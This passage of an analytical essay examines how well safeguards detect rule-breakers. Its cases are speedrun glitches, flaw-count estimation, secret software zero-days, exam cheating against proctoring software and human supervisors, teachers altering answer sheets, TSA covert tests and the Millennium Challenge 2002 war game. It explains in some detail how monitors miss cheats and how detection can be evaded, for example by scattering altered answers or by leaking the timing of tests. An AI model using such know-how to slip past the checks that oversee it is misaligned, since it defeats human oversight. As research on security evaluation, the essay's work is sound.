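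The model is better at describing the trend than at predicting individual records. When Erdil and Sevilla fitted it to the first ten records in each category and used it to predict later improvements, its average error was 0.59 percentage points, compared with 0.77 for predicting no improvement. The middle 95% of likely improvements at any stage spans about a fiftyfold range, so an occasional large jump is compatible with the model. A few categories also switched suddenly from slow to fast progress, which Erdil and Sevilla did not try to model.

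The fit can't show how low times will eventually go, because the average estimate of β was so close to −1 that the data are compatible with two patterns. If β is below −1, the formula makes the record approach a fixed time above zero. If β is −1 or higher, the record keeps falling towards zero, which is impossible in a real game, so any game that follows this pattern must eventually depart from it.

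The timing of records also shows that repetition at a steady rate can't explain the progress. If players made random attempts at a constant rate, with no change in skill or method, a record that beats 90% of attempts would take ten more attempts to break on average. The new record, perhaps in the top 5%, would take about 20. The gaps between records would keep growing, by a factor of about 2.7 each time. Erdil and Sevilla found that the gaps stayed roughly constant or grew slowly, so either the number of attempts was growing very fast or players were getting better at making them.

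There are several reasons not to assume that each new record marks a newly found glitch, or that smaller improvements in the times mean few glitches remain.

Many records come from better play with known tricks. In 2016 the *Super Mario Bros.* runner darbian could perform the 2014 trick in about 10% of attempts and a difficult version of the wrong-pipe trick in about 3%. If the two tricks were independent, both would work in about one run in 330. A player can therefore break the record by making enough attempts, without discovering a new trick. Since September 2023 runners of the game have set eight more records, and they could save time only in the last level.

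Other glitches never appear in the record because they may save no time, like making an enemy invisible, or may get their own category, like skipping most of a game. Small gains in *Super Mario Bros.* can also go unrecorded, because the game moves on from most levels only at fixed intervals of about a third of a second. A player who finishes a level slightly sooner usually waits longer for the next one.

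### Estimating how many flaws remain

A better way to estimate what remains is to look at how often searchers find the same things. Ecologists use the first method to count animals they can't see. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and check how many of the next catch are marked.

Suppose one team finds 40 flaws in a program and another team, working independently, finds 30, including 12 that the first team also found. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40 flaws, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the flaws in the program, the total is 100. The general formula multiplies the two teams' counts and divides by the overlap: 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. Together the teams found 58 different flaws (40 + 30 − 12), which leaves an estimated 42 undiscovered.

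The calculation assumes that all the flaws are equally easy to find. Suppose instead that a program has 20 easy flaws, which each team has a 90% chance of finding, and 80 hard ones, which each team has a 15% chance of finding. Each team will find about 30 flaws, 18 easy and 12 hard. The two teams will share about 18, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives 30 × 30 / 18 = 50, half the true number. The error will tend to be larger if the teams have the same training, like the clerks in the expenses example.

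The second method, the Good–Turing estimate, needs only a set of reports. The mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed it to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before, which here means a previously unreported flaw. The estimate is the number of flaws reported exactly once, divided by the total number of reports. If 30 of 200 reports name a flaw that no other report names, the chance is about 15%.

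If a randomly chosen one of the 200 reports had arrived last, it would have been new only if no other report named the same flaw. That is true of 30 of the 200, or 15%. The next report should have about the same chance of naming a new flaw, provided the same kinds of people keep searching in the same way. The 15% does not estimate how many flaws remain, because a few flaws that are moderately hard to find could produce the same figure as thousands that are very hard to find.

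Both methods fail if some flaws are invisible to everyone searching, perhaps because finding them takes a tool or knowledge that no searcher has. If the first program had 100 additional flaws of this kind, the teams would still find 40 and 30 flaws and share 12, so the estimate would still be 100. The true total would be 200, and 142 flaws would remain instead of 42. Adding 100 invisible flaws to the second program would not change any of the 200 reports, so its estimate would still be 15%.

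That 15% would still be a good forecast for the searchers who produced the reports, but it would be useless for a newcomer who could see the hidden flaws, such as a specialist from another field or an AI system. AI systems have already found flaws in software that people had examined for years. When new reports become rarer, a designer can conclude that the current searchers are running out of flaws they can find, but not that the system has few flaws left.

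### A flaw that players missed for 40 years

*Super Mario Bros.* contained a flaw of this sort. Time Extension's *It's A Glitch That Makes Anything Possible* (2026) reported in April that a team working with the speedrunner Kosmic had achieved arbitrary code execution, which makes the game run instructions supplied by the player. Players can use it to go to any level or straight to the ending. It works on the version for the Famicom Disk System, a disk drive that Nintendo sold in Japan, and the team has made it work on a real console at least three times.

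This glitch is far more powerful than any in the table of records, but it hasn't affected the record because, as Kotaku notes, the preparation takes so long that finishing the game normally is still faster. Record times are therefore an incomplete measure of what speedrunners have found.

The discovery began when a casual player's copy of the game's Japanese sequel crashed and the player posted a clip online. According to GamesRadar+'s *Super Mario Bros 2 player crashes the game casually posts the clip*, speedrunners noticed it several weeks later and realised what the crash might allow. They got code execution working in the sequel, and one of them, threecreepio, began looking for something similar in the original in early 2025. By his own account, he was "confident that it was of course not possible".

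He spent much of the year running into dead ends, and near the end he began asking other experts for help. The solution combined several people's knowledge. While talking with Kosmic, threecreepio realised that one type of enemy turns into another after the player has beaten the game once, and that the replacement could move where they needed it. That only got them as far as an unpredictable part of the console's memory. OnehundredthCoin heard Kosmic mention the problem on a livestream and offered to help. He had recently studied in detail how the graphics chip behaves when a program reads from that part of memory. Simplistic6502 then saw that playing as Mario's brother Luigi would shift the result slightly, which opened the last part of the route.

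In terms of the estimates above, the flaw became visible when people with different knowledge started working on it together. This is only one case, and it comes from the finders' own account. Most players wanted to save time and had little reason to look for a slow, elaborate way to reach the ending, so the flaw did not necessarily resist 40 years of determined searching. Once a small group had a promising lead, they needed about a year. How long a system has been open to attack can be a poor guide to how much effort anyone has put into a particular kind of attack.

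Experts had now been wrong three times about what was possible in this game, counting the flagpole glitch and the 2023 trick. These cases show that experienced searchers can agree that something is out of reach without good evidence for it. They can't show how often such judgements are wrong in general, because news stories cover supposedly impossible feats that somebody achieves and not those that nobody does.

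### How long do software flaws stay secret?

Glitch hunters usually publish what they find, whereas people who attack computer systems often keep their finds secret. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, obtained rare data on such secrets for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). They studied more than 200 flaws in real software and the programs written to exploit them. The flaws were "zero-days", meaning the software's makers did not know about them when a private research group first found them.

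On average, these flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years after the group found them. A quarter became public in less than about a year and a half, and a quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart also estimated that outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of a typical stock of these flaws after a year.

In a year, public searching found only about one in 18 of the flaws that the private group held, or about 11 from a stock of 200. If those flaws were typical, then by the reasoning used for the two teams, the public would also have found about one in 18 of all existing flaws that year.

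The group's flaws may not have been typical, because it had skilled specialists and wanted flaws it could exploit, which may be harder to find than average. That would make the overlap unusually low and the estimated total too high. The 5.7% also leaves out anyone who found the same flaw and kept quiet, so the true rate of rediscovery was probably higher. The data come from a single group and end in 2016, before AI systems could do this kind of work.

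Even so, a low overlap is a problem for rule designers who rely on finding flaws before their opponents do. If a company's testers find only one in 18 of the flaws that attackers know about, fixing everything the testers report will still leave attackers with about 94% of those flaws.

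## How often do exam cheats get past the safeguards?

Exam cheats have even more reason to keep quiet than the private group that held secret software flaws. When a candidate cheats successfully, the mark looks ordinary and nobody reports the cheating. An exam board therefore can't tell from its own records what share of cheats its safeguards catch.

Asking students gives only a rough idea of how many cheat. *Catching Cheating Students* (Levitt and Lin, 2015) cites a survey of 8,000 North American college students in which 11% admitted copying from someone in an exam without that person's knowledge. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys designed to make such admissions less embarrassing, in which 20% to 34% of college students reported using AI to cheat. These surveys don't show whether the students did so once or repeatedly.

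Researchers who want something firmer have two options. They can plant cheats, or they can look for traces that cheating leaves in the answers.

### Six planted cheats

When the pandemic closed its campus in 2020, the University of Twente in the Netherlands had to decide whether to supervise exams with software. In *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues (2021) tested Proctorio, a program that monitors candidates at home through their camera, microphone and keyboard. It gives each recording a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and teachers can then check the recordings.

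Thirty of the university's 720 computer science undergraduates volunteered, and the university paid them to sit a mock version of an exam they had already taken. The researchers asked six of them to cheat by any technical means they could devise, and five others to act nervously to provoke false alarms. The remaining 19 behaved as they would in a real exam.

Proctorio flagged none of the six cheats. Six staff members, who did not know the students' roles, then reviewed the recordings and caught one cheat, who had locked herself out of the test several times while trying to switch screens. They also wrongly suspected one of the 24 honest students.

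On its default settings, Proctorio gave no recording a score above 51, and its range for high suspicion starts at 60. It therefore produced no false accusations, but it also missed all six cheats. Another Dutch university advises staff always to review the most suspicious 20% of recordings. That group included one of the six cheats, about as many as random selection would have found. Bergmans and colleagues then adjusted the settings for each cheat, using their knowledge of who had cheated and how, but still could not get three of the six into the top 20%.

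The reviewers' results depended partly on the software. They watched a recording in full only if its score was above 30, and only spot-checked it if the score was 20 or below. They all found watching whole recordings so boring that they switched to clicking through the highlights Proctorio had marked.

Six cheats are too few for a precise estimate. Suppose the software catches each cheat with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then misses all six with probability (1 − *p*)⁶. The upper end of a 95% confidence interval is the value of *p* at which this would happen only 2.5% of the time:

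*p* = 1 − 0.025^(1/6) ≈ 0.46

The result is therefore compatible with any sensitivity from 0% to about 46%. For the reviewers, who caught one of the six, the same method gives a range of 0.4% to 64%.

Bergmans and colleagues put Proctorio's sensitivity "at very close to zero", but their sample is too small to establish that. Software that caught 10% of cheats would miss all six cheats more than half the time, and software that caught 30% would do so about one time in eight. The experiment does rule out high sensitivity, since software that caught 80% of cheats would miss all six only about once in 16,000 trials. To show that sensitivity was below 5%, the researchers would have needed 72 cheats in a row to go undetected.

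These calculations also assume that the six attempts were independent, but they weren't. The researchers told the cheats who the others were so that they could exchange ideas, and most settled on similar methods. As with the twenty clerks searching for loopholes in the expenses rule, similar attempts provide much less information than independent ones.

The cheats had advantages over an ordinary candidate. They were technically able, they could confer, and they risked nothing, so they may have looked calmer than a student whose degree was at stake. But they may not have needed their technical ability. Bergmans and colleagues had asked for technical methods because an earlier, informal test had shown that Proctorio was virtually unable to detect old-fashioned ones such as cheat sheets.

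### Undercover candidates

Old-fashioned cheating methods also work when a person is watching. Caveon, an American exam-security company, had testers register as ordinary candidates and attempt scripted violations in more than 100 sittings of professional certification and licensing exams in the United States. The testers completed more than 90% of these violations undetected, according to the company's announcement, *Testing Proctors Miss More Than 90% of Cheating Attempts* (2026).

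At test centres, 97% of the testers got printed notes or other banned material past check-in, and everyone who did so used it during the exam. About half took at least one phone into the room. Of those with a concealed phone, 85% photographed exam questions, and supervisors caught only 18%, always after they had taken the photographs. In remote exams, 91% kept notes within reach and used them unnoticed, and 60% finished the exam with another person in the room. Supervisors who noticed a violation usually gave a warning and let the candidate continue.

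Caveon gains if its clients lose faith in human supervisors, because it sells an alternative. The same announcement promotes its monitoring platform and its software for designing exams. The company also studied only exams whose owners had asked for their safeguards to be tested, and those exams may not be typical. Some of the percentages are also hard to interpret. For example, 31% of remote testers took an unauthorised break out of the camera's view and returned unchallenged, but Caveon does not say how many tried.

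A defeat rate above 90% across more than 100 sittings is unlikely to be bad luck. It is also unlikely to reflect a large capability gap, because keeping a sheet of notes within reach takes no special skill. However, the testers had training and a script, and they had no licence to lose if a supervisor caught them.

### Finding copied answers

Researchers can use statistical tests to look for cheating in real exams, where candidates have something to lose. Levitt and Lin studied an introductory science course with 242 students at a top American university. Two students had reported seeing others cheat in a midterm exam supervised by a single teaching assistant. The professor asked the culprits to confess and then threatened to call in Steven Levitt, an economist well known for his work on cheating, but nobody came forward.

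Levitt and Lin looked for pairs of students who shared too many wrong answers. Agreement on right answers is weak evidence of copying, because two students who know the material will often both choose the right answer. Shared wrong answers are stronger evidence, because each question had three wrong options and two students working separately will often choose different ones.

The researchers used each student's marks on the course's exams to estimate the chance that the student would choose each option on a given question. If two students *i* and *j* work independently, the chance that they both choose a particular wrong option is the product of their separate chances. The expected number of shared wrong answers is therefore

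Σ (*b*ᵢ*b*ⱼ + *c*ᵢ*c*ⱼ + *d*ᵢ*d*ⱼ)

where *b*, *c* and *d* are the chances of choosing the three wrong options, and the sum runs over all the questions. A pair becomes suspicious when the actual number is far above this.

On the midterm, a typical pair of students shared about 2.3 wrong answers, while pairs sitting side by side shared about 3.4. Neighbouring pairs were 62 times as likely as random pairs to be among the most suspicious 0.1% of all pairs, and about 12 times as likely to be in the next 0.4%. If honest neighbours share wrong answers only as often as random pairs do, chance would account for only about one in 62 of the neighbouring pairs in the top group, and about one in 12 in the next. Levitt and Lin concluded that at least 10% of the class had cheated.

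Friends who study together might also make the same mistakes, so the researchers used the final exam to check. Students chose their seats as usual, and the researchers recorded the choices before moving everyone to random seats. The excess of shared wrong answers disappeared, even among students who had chosen to sit together. If studying together had caused the excess on the midterm, it should have persisted among those students after they were separated. An excess of shared right answers suggested that about four students might still have copied.

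The professor sent the names of the six most suspicious pairs to the dean's office. Four of the twelve students confessed before the office cancelled their hearing under pressure from parents.

Levitt told The Harvard Crimson (2015) that he hoped the study would show how easy it is to cheat when nobody intervenes, to catch cheats, and to prevent cheating. How easy it is to catch cheats depends on how they cheat. The test catches students who copy many wrong answers from someone nearby. It has little chance of catching a student who copies only a few answers or copies from a nearly perfect paper, and no chance of catching one who gets the answers from a phone.

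Random seating was also only one of several changes. The final had four supervisors instead of one and two versions of the paper with the questions in different orders, and the class had already heard that Levitt might investigate. Any of these could have stopped the copying. *Detecting and Preventing Cheating in Exams* (Cagala, Glogowsky and Rincke, 2024) provides better evidence about supervision, from a field experiment in undergraduate exams. At least 7.7% of neighbouring pairs copied under ordinary supervision, and close supervision eliminated it. Pairs of academically weaker students copied more.

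### Teachers who change the answers

In Chicago's public schools in the 1990s, some of the people responsible for exam security were in a good position to cheat. School staff received the papers a week or two in advance. After the exam, they erased stray pencil marks and darkened faint ones on the answer sheets before sending them to the central office. Anyone doing this could change wrong answers to right ones with very little skill.

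In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) estimate that serious cheating by teachers or administrators took place in at least 4% to 5% of elementary school classrooms each year. They looked for classes that showed two signs together. The first is a sharp rise in scores followed by little progress or a fall the next year, because the children never learned the material. The second is an unusual pattern of answers, which they measured in four ways. For one measure, they found the block of identical answers in each class that was least likely to have arisen by chance. For another, they checked how often children got hard questions right while missing easy ones.

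A good teacher can also produce a sharp rise in scores, and odd answers can arise by chance. But in most classrooms, erratic scores and odd answers are only weakly related. Jacob and Levitt measured this relationship among classrooms with unremarkable answers and used it to predict how many of the classrooms with the strangest answers would also have erratic scores. The actual number was far higher, and they attributed the excess to cheating.

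In spring 2002 the school system let Jacob and Levitt check their method for detecting cheating by teachers (*Catching Cheating Teachers*, 2002). They sorted 117 classrooms into groups, and specially trained staff then retested the students with a different version of the exam, three to four weeks after the original. The staff kept the answer sheets under close guard. On the scale the researchers used, a typical child gains about 15 points a year.

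| Classrooms | Gain over the previous year in reading | Change on the reading retest | Change on the maths retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strange answers and large gains | 28.8 | −16.2 | −10.7 |
| Strange answers without large gains | 16.6 | −8.8 | −10.5 |
| Large gains without strange answers | 20.6 | +0.5 | −3.3 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | 14.5 | −2.3 | −2.3 |

When retested within a month, the most suspicious classrooms lost more than a year's progress in reading. Children may have tried less hard because the retest did not count, but that should have lowered scores in every group. Classrooms with large gains and normal answers kept almost all of their gains, so the method distinguished cheating from good teaching well.

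The retest gives much less information about the cheats the method missed. If 4% to 5% of classrooms cheated, the 24 chosen at random would have included only about one cheating classroom. The staff also retested four classrooms because of anonymous tips. None of the four looked suspicious enough for the method to select, yet their reading scores fell by 6.8 points on average. Four classrooms are too few to establish much, but some of them may have cheated.

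For *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt estimated sensitivity directly by altering the recorded answers of real classrooms and checking how often their method noticed.

| Wrong answers changed to right ones | Detected if changed in a block | Detected if scattered at random |
|---|---|---|
| Three, for a quarter of the class | 4% | 2% |
| Six, for half the class | Less than 60% | 34% |
| Six, for the whole class | Very likely | Almost always |

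In Jacob and Levitt's simulations, scattering the changed answers at random, which they call the more sophisticated approach, cut the detection rate by roughly half. Changing fewer answers for fewer children cut it by more than 90%, because scores vary so much from year to year that a small boost is hard to distinguish from normal variation. A teacher who had studied the four measures could probably avoid detection more often than one who scattered the changes at random.

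Cheats can also avoid this method without changing any answers. A teacher who gives the class extra time, for example, leaves no strange pattern.

Jacob and Levitt thought individual teachers did most of the cheating they found, although administrators were probably responsible in at least two schools. *Bad Apples or Bad Orchards?*, a later study of cheating scandals, argues that large outbreaks tend to arise when school and district leaders coordinate the cheating. If so, a safeguard that relies on those leaders to supervise teachers would fail no matter how skilled the teachers were.

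### What happens when the stakes rise

The Chicago data also show how cheating responds to incentives. From 1996 the city put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached national norms in reading, and a school that failed to improve could lose all its staff. The city also began holding back pupils in certain grades who did not reach minimum scores.

After these changes, cheating rose sharply in low-achieving classrooms but not in average or better ones, where the new rules posed little threat. Under Jacob and Levitt's strictest definition, an average of 1.1% of classrooms counted as cheating on any one subject test. For a classroom one standard deviation below average in earlier achievement, the two policies were associated with increases of about 0.4 and 0.65 percentage points. The city did not replace the staff of any elementary school on probation during this period,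 so the threat alone seems to have prompted the extra cheating.

Teachers also responded to how easy cheating was. They were roughly 50% more likely to cheat when they supervised their own pupils. Cheating was 65% less common in classrooms with pupils from more than one grade, where a teacher would have had to handle two exams with different answers. It was more common where more of the pupils' scores counted towards the official results.

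These are associations, since nobody assigned the incentives at random. Moderate cheating was also hard to detect, so part of the increase could have come from existing cheats who began to change more answers. Even so, the pattern is hard to explain by skill, because the new policies gave teachers in struggling schools a stronger motive to cheat without making them any better at it.

Cheating can also increase when it becomes easier. According to *Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for educators, when universities switched to unsupervised online exams during the pandemic, before ChatGPT was released, cheating rose so much that more students appeared to be cheating than not.

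### When AI supplies the answers

Chatbots let a student with little knowledge of a subject produce good answers. The best-known early test was a blind experiment at the University of Reading in Britain, published as *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024). According to Scimex's *AI-generated exam submissions evade detection at reputable university*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues submitted entirely AI-written work for 33 invented psychology students. Markers failed to detect 94% of it and on average gave it higher grades than real students' work. Today's models write much better than those of 2024, so that figure is now mainly of historical interest.

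In spring 2026, Roberto Serrano, an economics professor at Brown University, allowed take-home exams on a difficult course. eDiscovery Today's *Scores Fell 50%* (2026) reports that 86 students signed up, when the course normally had no more than 30. Serrano came to suspect that students were using AI and held the final in person. The Decoder reports that the average fell from 96% on the midterm to 48.6% on the final, the lowest in the course's history. The two exams may have differed in difficulty, so the fall does not measure how many students cheated. The jump in enrolment suggests that weak safeguards may also attract people who intend to exploit them.

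In-person supervision seems to prevent most of this. Rismanchian and colleagues analysed 12.2 million response times from a mathematics placement test used by more than 400 American colleges. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require manipulating a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 11.6% in unsupervised tests but did not detectably change in tests supervised in person.

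The students' answers followed a similar pattern. Relative to graph problems, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose by 85% in unsupervised tests and fell by 25% in supervised ones. Rismanchian and colleagues attribute the fall to students learning less because they had let AI do their practice problems. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns the test. A few students could also have used AI under supervision without noticeably changing the averages.

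A study of one exam suggests that the number of cheats who get past the safeguards is not always small. In *Detecting AI-Assisted Cheating in Online Exams through Behavior Analytics*, Gökhan Akçapınar (2025) of Hacettepe University in Türkiye recorded how 52 first-year students used their computers during a programming exam in a supervised laboratory. The students had 90 seconds for each of 25 multiple-choice questions, presented in random order, and knew that they had to stay on the exam page. Akçapınar grouped them by how often they selected text, right-clicked or left the page, because tools that answer exam questions usually require some of these actions. About 33% of the students showed suspicious patterns.

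*Early Prediction of AI-Assisted Cheating Risk in Online Exams Through Learning Analytics* (Akçapınar, 2026) applied a different rule to the same records and labelled 23 of the 52 students (44%) high-risk because they had copied text, right-clicked or left the page on at least five questions. Thirteen of these 23 students scored 80 or more, while none of the other 29 scored above 76.

The high scores are consistent with outside help but don't prove it, and Akçapınar treats the labels as a measure of risk, not of confirmed cheating. The estimate depends on the rule, since it rose by eleven percentage points without any new data. Both rules would miss a student who used a hidden phone and never touched the exam computer.

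The high-risk students do not seem to have been unusually capable. In the first eight weeks of the course, they submitted an average of 4.0 assignments, compared with 8.8 for the others. If they used AI, it gave them an advantage in the exam that they had not gained through study.

### Catching cheats and discouraging them

Caveon's testers got past supervisors more than 90% of the time, yet Cagala and colleagues found that close supervision eliminated copying. The supervision may have differed in quality, but both results could be right even if it did not, because supervision can also deter people from trying. Suppose 200 of 1,000 candidates would cheat if nobody were watching, but only 20 try with supervisors in the room, and 18 of them succeed. Cheats get past the supervisors in 90% of attempts, but supervision has still cut successful cheating by 91%.

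Planted cheats can't reveal this effect, because researchers have told them to cheat and removed the risk. Bergmans and colleagues compared Proctorio to a placebo, because a clear majority of their volunteers thought it would prevent cheating, although it had caught nobody. They doubted that it would deter students who were confident in their technical ability, some of whom might enjoy the challenge.

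Discouraging cheating with words is harder. Mukherjee, Rohles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of privacy-non-invasive interventions on cheating prevention and user experience*, gave 997 people an unsupervised, simulated online test. A reminder of an honour code, shown during the test, reduced cheating more than a warning about punishment or a message about monitoring. But in the real exams that Cagala and colleagues studied, signing an honesty declaration doubled cheating. Their follow-up experiments suggest that the declaration weakened the social norm against cheating. The two experiments differed in wording, timing and what participants stood to lose, so they don't establish when such appeals work.

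Mukherjee and colleagues also cite earlier research in which the likelihood of being caught deterred students more than the severity of the punishment. Supervisors who miss most violations can therefore still deter cheating if candidates overestimate how much they catch. A candidate who knows that supervisors miss nine attempts in ten, and usually give only a warning for the tenth, has much less reason not to cheat.

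## What do covert tests and war games show about skilled opponents?

Like exam boards, airports don't know how much they miss, because nobody reports a weapon that gets through unnoticed. Authorities therefore run covert tests, in which testers pose as passengers and try to carry forbidden items past guards who don't know they are being tested. Caveon's undercover exam candidates did much the same. War games can go further, because the opponent commands a whole force and can change plans during the game.

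### Auditors against airport checkpoints

In 2015, undercover testers got mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints at American airports in 67 of 70 attempts. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) attributes the figure to officials who had heard the results. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for screening, caught the other three attempts. By the method used earlier for Proctorio's six cheats, three detections in 70 attempts are compatible with a sensitivity between about 1% and 12%.

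The testers of 2015 worked for John Roth, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, whose office audits the TSA from outside. In *TSA*, his statement to a House committee, Roth (2015) said they were auditors "without any special knowledge or training", and in a recording of the hearing broadcast by Naylor (2015), he said they had "no specialized training or skill". Fishel and colleagues called them "Red Teams", which suggests experts, and recalled that in 2013 John Pistole, then head of the TSA, had described red-team testers to Congress as "super terrorists" who knew the screening rules exactly. But Pistole was apparently talking about the TSA's own testers.

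The results are classified, so Roth could not confirm the figure of 67. He called the results "disappointing and troubling" and said they were consistent across all eight airports, which varied in size and included some with private screeners. The failures involved machines, procedures and people.

If the reported figure is right, people with no special skill defeated the checkpoints about 96% of the time. But they risked nothing, and each could prepare for a single attempt, while the TSA had to screen more than 1.8 million passengers a day. A novice auditor can also carry out a plan drawn up by colleagues who know the system well. Roth's office had plenty of experience, with eight covert audits of passenger and baggage screening since 2004, according to *Frustrated Travelers* (Roth, 2016).

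A second round of tests followed in 2017. Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, asked a source whether the failure rate was 80%, and the source replied that they were "in the ballpark". The trade magazine article *TSA Fails Deplorably in Latest Undercover Airport Security Tests*, from Security Sales & Integration, adds that the testers were secretaries and administrative workers, not security experts. If so, the testers again defeated screening at a high rate without any advantage in skill. But this description of the testers comes from an unnamed source, whereas Roth described the 2015 testers in testimony to Congress.

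Kerley and Cook's source said the TSA had done better than in 2015. The fall in the failure rate from 96% to about 80% can't establish that, because the number of tests in 2017 is secret. A rate of 80% in 20 tests would be compatible with a true rate from 56% to 94%, while the same rate in 200 tests would be compatible with one from 74% to 85%. The airports, the forbidden items and the ways of hiding them may also have changed, and a change in the difficulty of the tests could create the appearance of improvement or hide a real one.

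### How covert tests go wrong

The TSA also tests itself. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined these tests in *Aviation Security* (2019). Two TSA offices ran them. The Inspection office tested the whole system, including the machines and the written procedures, while the Security Operations office tested only whether screeners followed the procedures.

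Managers at the TSA's Security Operations office chose what to test mainly by their judgement of which steps screeners tended to get wrong. They did not work with intelligence agencies or use the TSA's formal assessment of the most likely and most harmful attacks. The 2016 assessment included 20 attack scenarios involving one type of screening lane, but only one of the office's 30 test scenarios for 2017 used that type. Screeners could therefore do well on the tests while the TSA learned little about the attacks it considered most serious. *Aviation Security* (Johnson, 2019), a GAO official's testimony to Congress, reports that the office began choosing scenarios by risk in April 2019.

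More basically, the checkpoint scores did not meet the TSA's own standard for reliable data. About 80 local teams tested the airports in their own areas, and Security Operations sent teams from headquarters to repeat some of the same scenarios as a check. GAO compared the results, using about 12,000 tests from the 2017 fiscal year and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. In every six-month period, checkpoint screeners caught more in the local tests than in the headquarters tests, and the difference exceeded the TSA's limit. The results for checked baggage agreed much better.

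Screeners passed every local test that GAO's staff watched but failed many of the headquarters tests. The staff saw some likely reasons for the difference. At one airport, the official in charge of local testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests, which could have warned the screeners. At another, a screener said that colleagues often knew a test was in progress because the testers used the same bag every time.

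Even occasional leaks can badly distort a detection rate. The real rates are classified, but suppose screeners would catch 20% of hidden items in a true surprise test. If they recognise half of the tests and catch every item in those, the recorded rate will be

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 20% = 60%

or three times the true sensitivity.

The TSA reported the local results to the White House budget office as a measure of screener performance. The airport security directors also oversaw the local tests, so they had a reason to prefer high scores. GAO did not accuse anyone of cheating, and it thought differences in how local teams built and packed the test items could also have affected the results. From 2018, the directors' performance reviews took into account how closely the local and headquarters results agreed.

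Inspection was more careful. It picked airports at random and didn't tell the local director until just before testing began. Its teams tested several checkpoints at the same time and left after the first round, because word spreads quickly once screeners at one checkpoint learn of a test. It also ran enough tests, including 280 of one scenario in 2016, to give fairly precise estimates.

When a screener missed something, Security Operations required its testers to attribute the failure to a lack of knowledge, a lack of skill, or a failure to treat the step as important enough. This was an attempt to separate skill from knowledge and motive on the designer's side of the contest, but it didn't work well. The headquarters testers whom GAO watched chose the same cause for most failures, and said they chose it by default after ruling out the other two. The form had no category for a screener who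 knew the procedure, could perform it and took it seriously, but was tired or rushed.

Finding a weakness also does little good if nobody fixes it. Inspection submitted nine weaknesses to a process the TSA had set up in 2015 for such findings. By September 2018 the process had formally resolved none of them. Three had waited four, five and seven months for the TSA to decide which office should take charge. Johnson reported in June 2019 that eight were still open after 13 to 39 months and that a policy change had dealt with the ninth. By then the TSA had set deadlines for the main steps. Inspection said it helped other offices with temporary measures while the weaknesses remained open.

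Roth testified that the TSA had spent over $550 million on checked-baggage screening after a critical report in 2009, yet covert tests in 2014 found no improvement. An attacker who learned of a weakness in that screening could have used it for years.

### A war game that the weaker side was winning

The airport testers showed that an attacker may need little skill. Millennium Challenge 2002, an American war game, put a highly experienced opponent in charge of the attack. U.S. Joint Forces Command, which ran the game, called it the largest joint experiment the country had ever conducted. It cost $250 million and involved more than 13,500 service members, some in real aircraft and ships and others in computer simulations. Congress had required the game, and the command wanted to assess "rapid decisive operations", a new way of fighting that relied on superior information to win wars much faster.

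In the *Millennium Challenge* war game, set in 2007, a "blue" team of 350 people played the United States and a "red" team of 90 played a hostile country in the Persian Gulf (Zenko, 2015). Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, led the red team. General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, had picked him because he was "a devious sort of guy", and promised before the game that red would be able to win.

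Blue sent red an ultimatum that ended in a demand for surrender. Van Riper expected an attack, so he struck first, with missiles from land, sea and air and a swarm of small boats. He sent sensitive messages by courier to avoid blue's electronic eavesdropping. Zenko reports that the strike sank 19 ships, including an aircraft carrier, and Van Riper recalled that it was over in five or ten minutes.

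The controllers, who ran the game and ruled on the outcome of each battle, restored most of the fleet. Van Riper's own report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), says they counted only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship. They had worked backwards from the fewest ships blue needed to continue.

They also limited what red could do, both before and after the strike. Van Riper's report includes these examples:

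| What red wanted or had | What the controllers decided | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on blue forces arriving in the 17 days before play began | Not allowed | Blue could not revise its orders during that period |
| Attacks at night | Red could not start a battle; under a rule of 29 July, blue could on land | Too few staff for full play around the clock |
| Chemical weapons, if blue invaded | Not allowed | Out of character for the commander Van Riper was playing |
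| Troops on four islands, too strong for blue to attack with confidence | Those on two islands surrendered | Blue could concentrate on the other two |
| A commander whom blue could not find | The controllers supplied his location each day until his planned death | The story needed an ending |

On 29 July, five days after the game began, its director started sending orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff, including orders for red to switch on certain air defences so that blue could destroy them. Van Riper soon stepped down as commander but stayed on as an adviser.

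### The case for the controllers

Kernan defended the game at a press briefing, transcribed in the Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said Van Riper had treated an experiment, which tries out new ideas, as an exercise, which tests how well troops carry out established methods. The command wanted to see how commanders planned and shared information, and it had real troops waiting. Some transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. If red had contaminated a landing zone with simulated chemicals, blue would have waited or landed elsewhere in a real war, but the organisers had no time to wait and little spare training ground for another landing.

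He also argued that the simulation had made the fleet too easy to hit. The real ships had to keep to peacetime training lanes near the coast, and the software moved the simulated ships to the same positions. The Navy would normally have stayed over the horizon. The controllers had also turned off some of the ships' automatic defences, which had been firing at simulated civilian traffic.

These faults make the 19 sinkings poor evidence of what would happen in a real war, but one detail in Van Riper's report supports part of his case. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience had assessed the damage independently of the controllers. When the organisers discovered that the simulation had wrongly prevented blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft, the officer removed every hit by those missiles and concluded that blue would have lost only one fewer ship. The officer did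 not correct for the fleet's position or its other missing defences.

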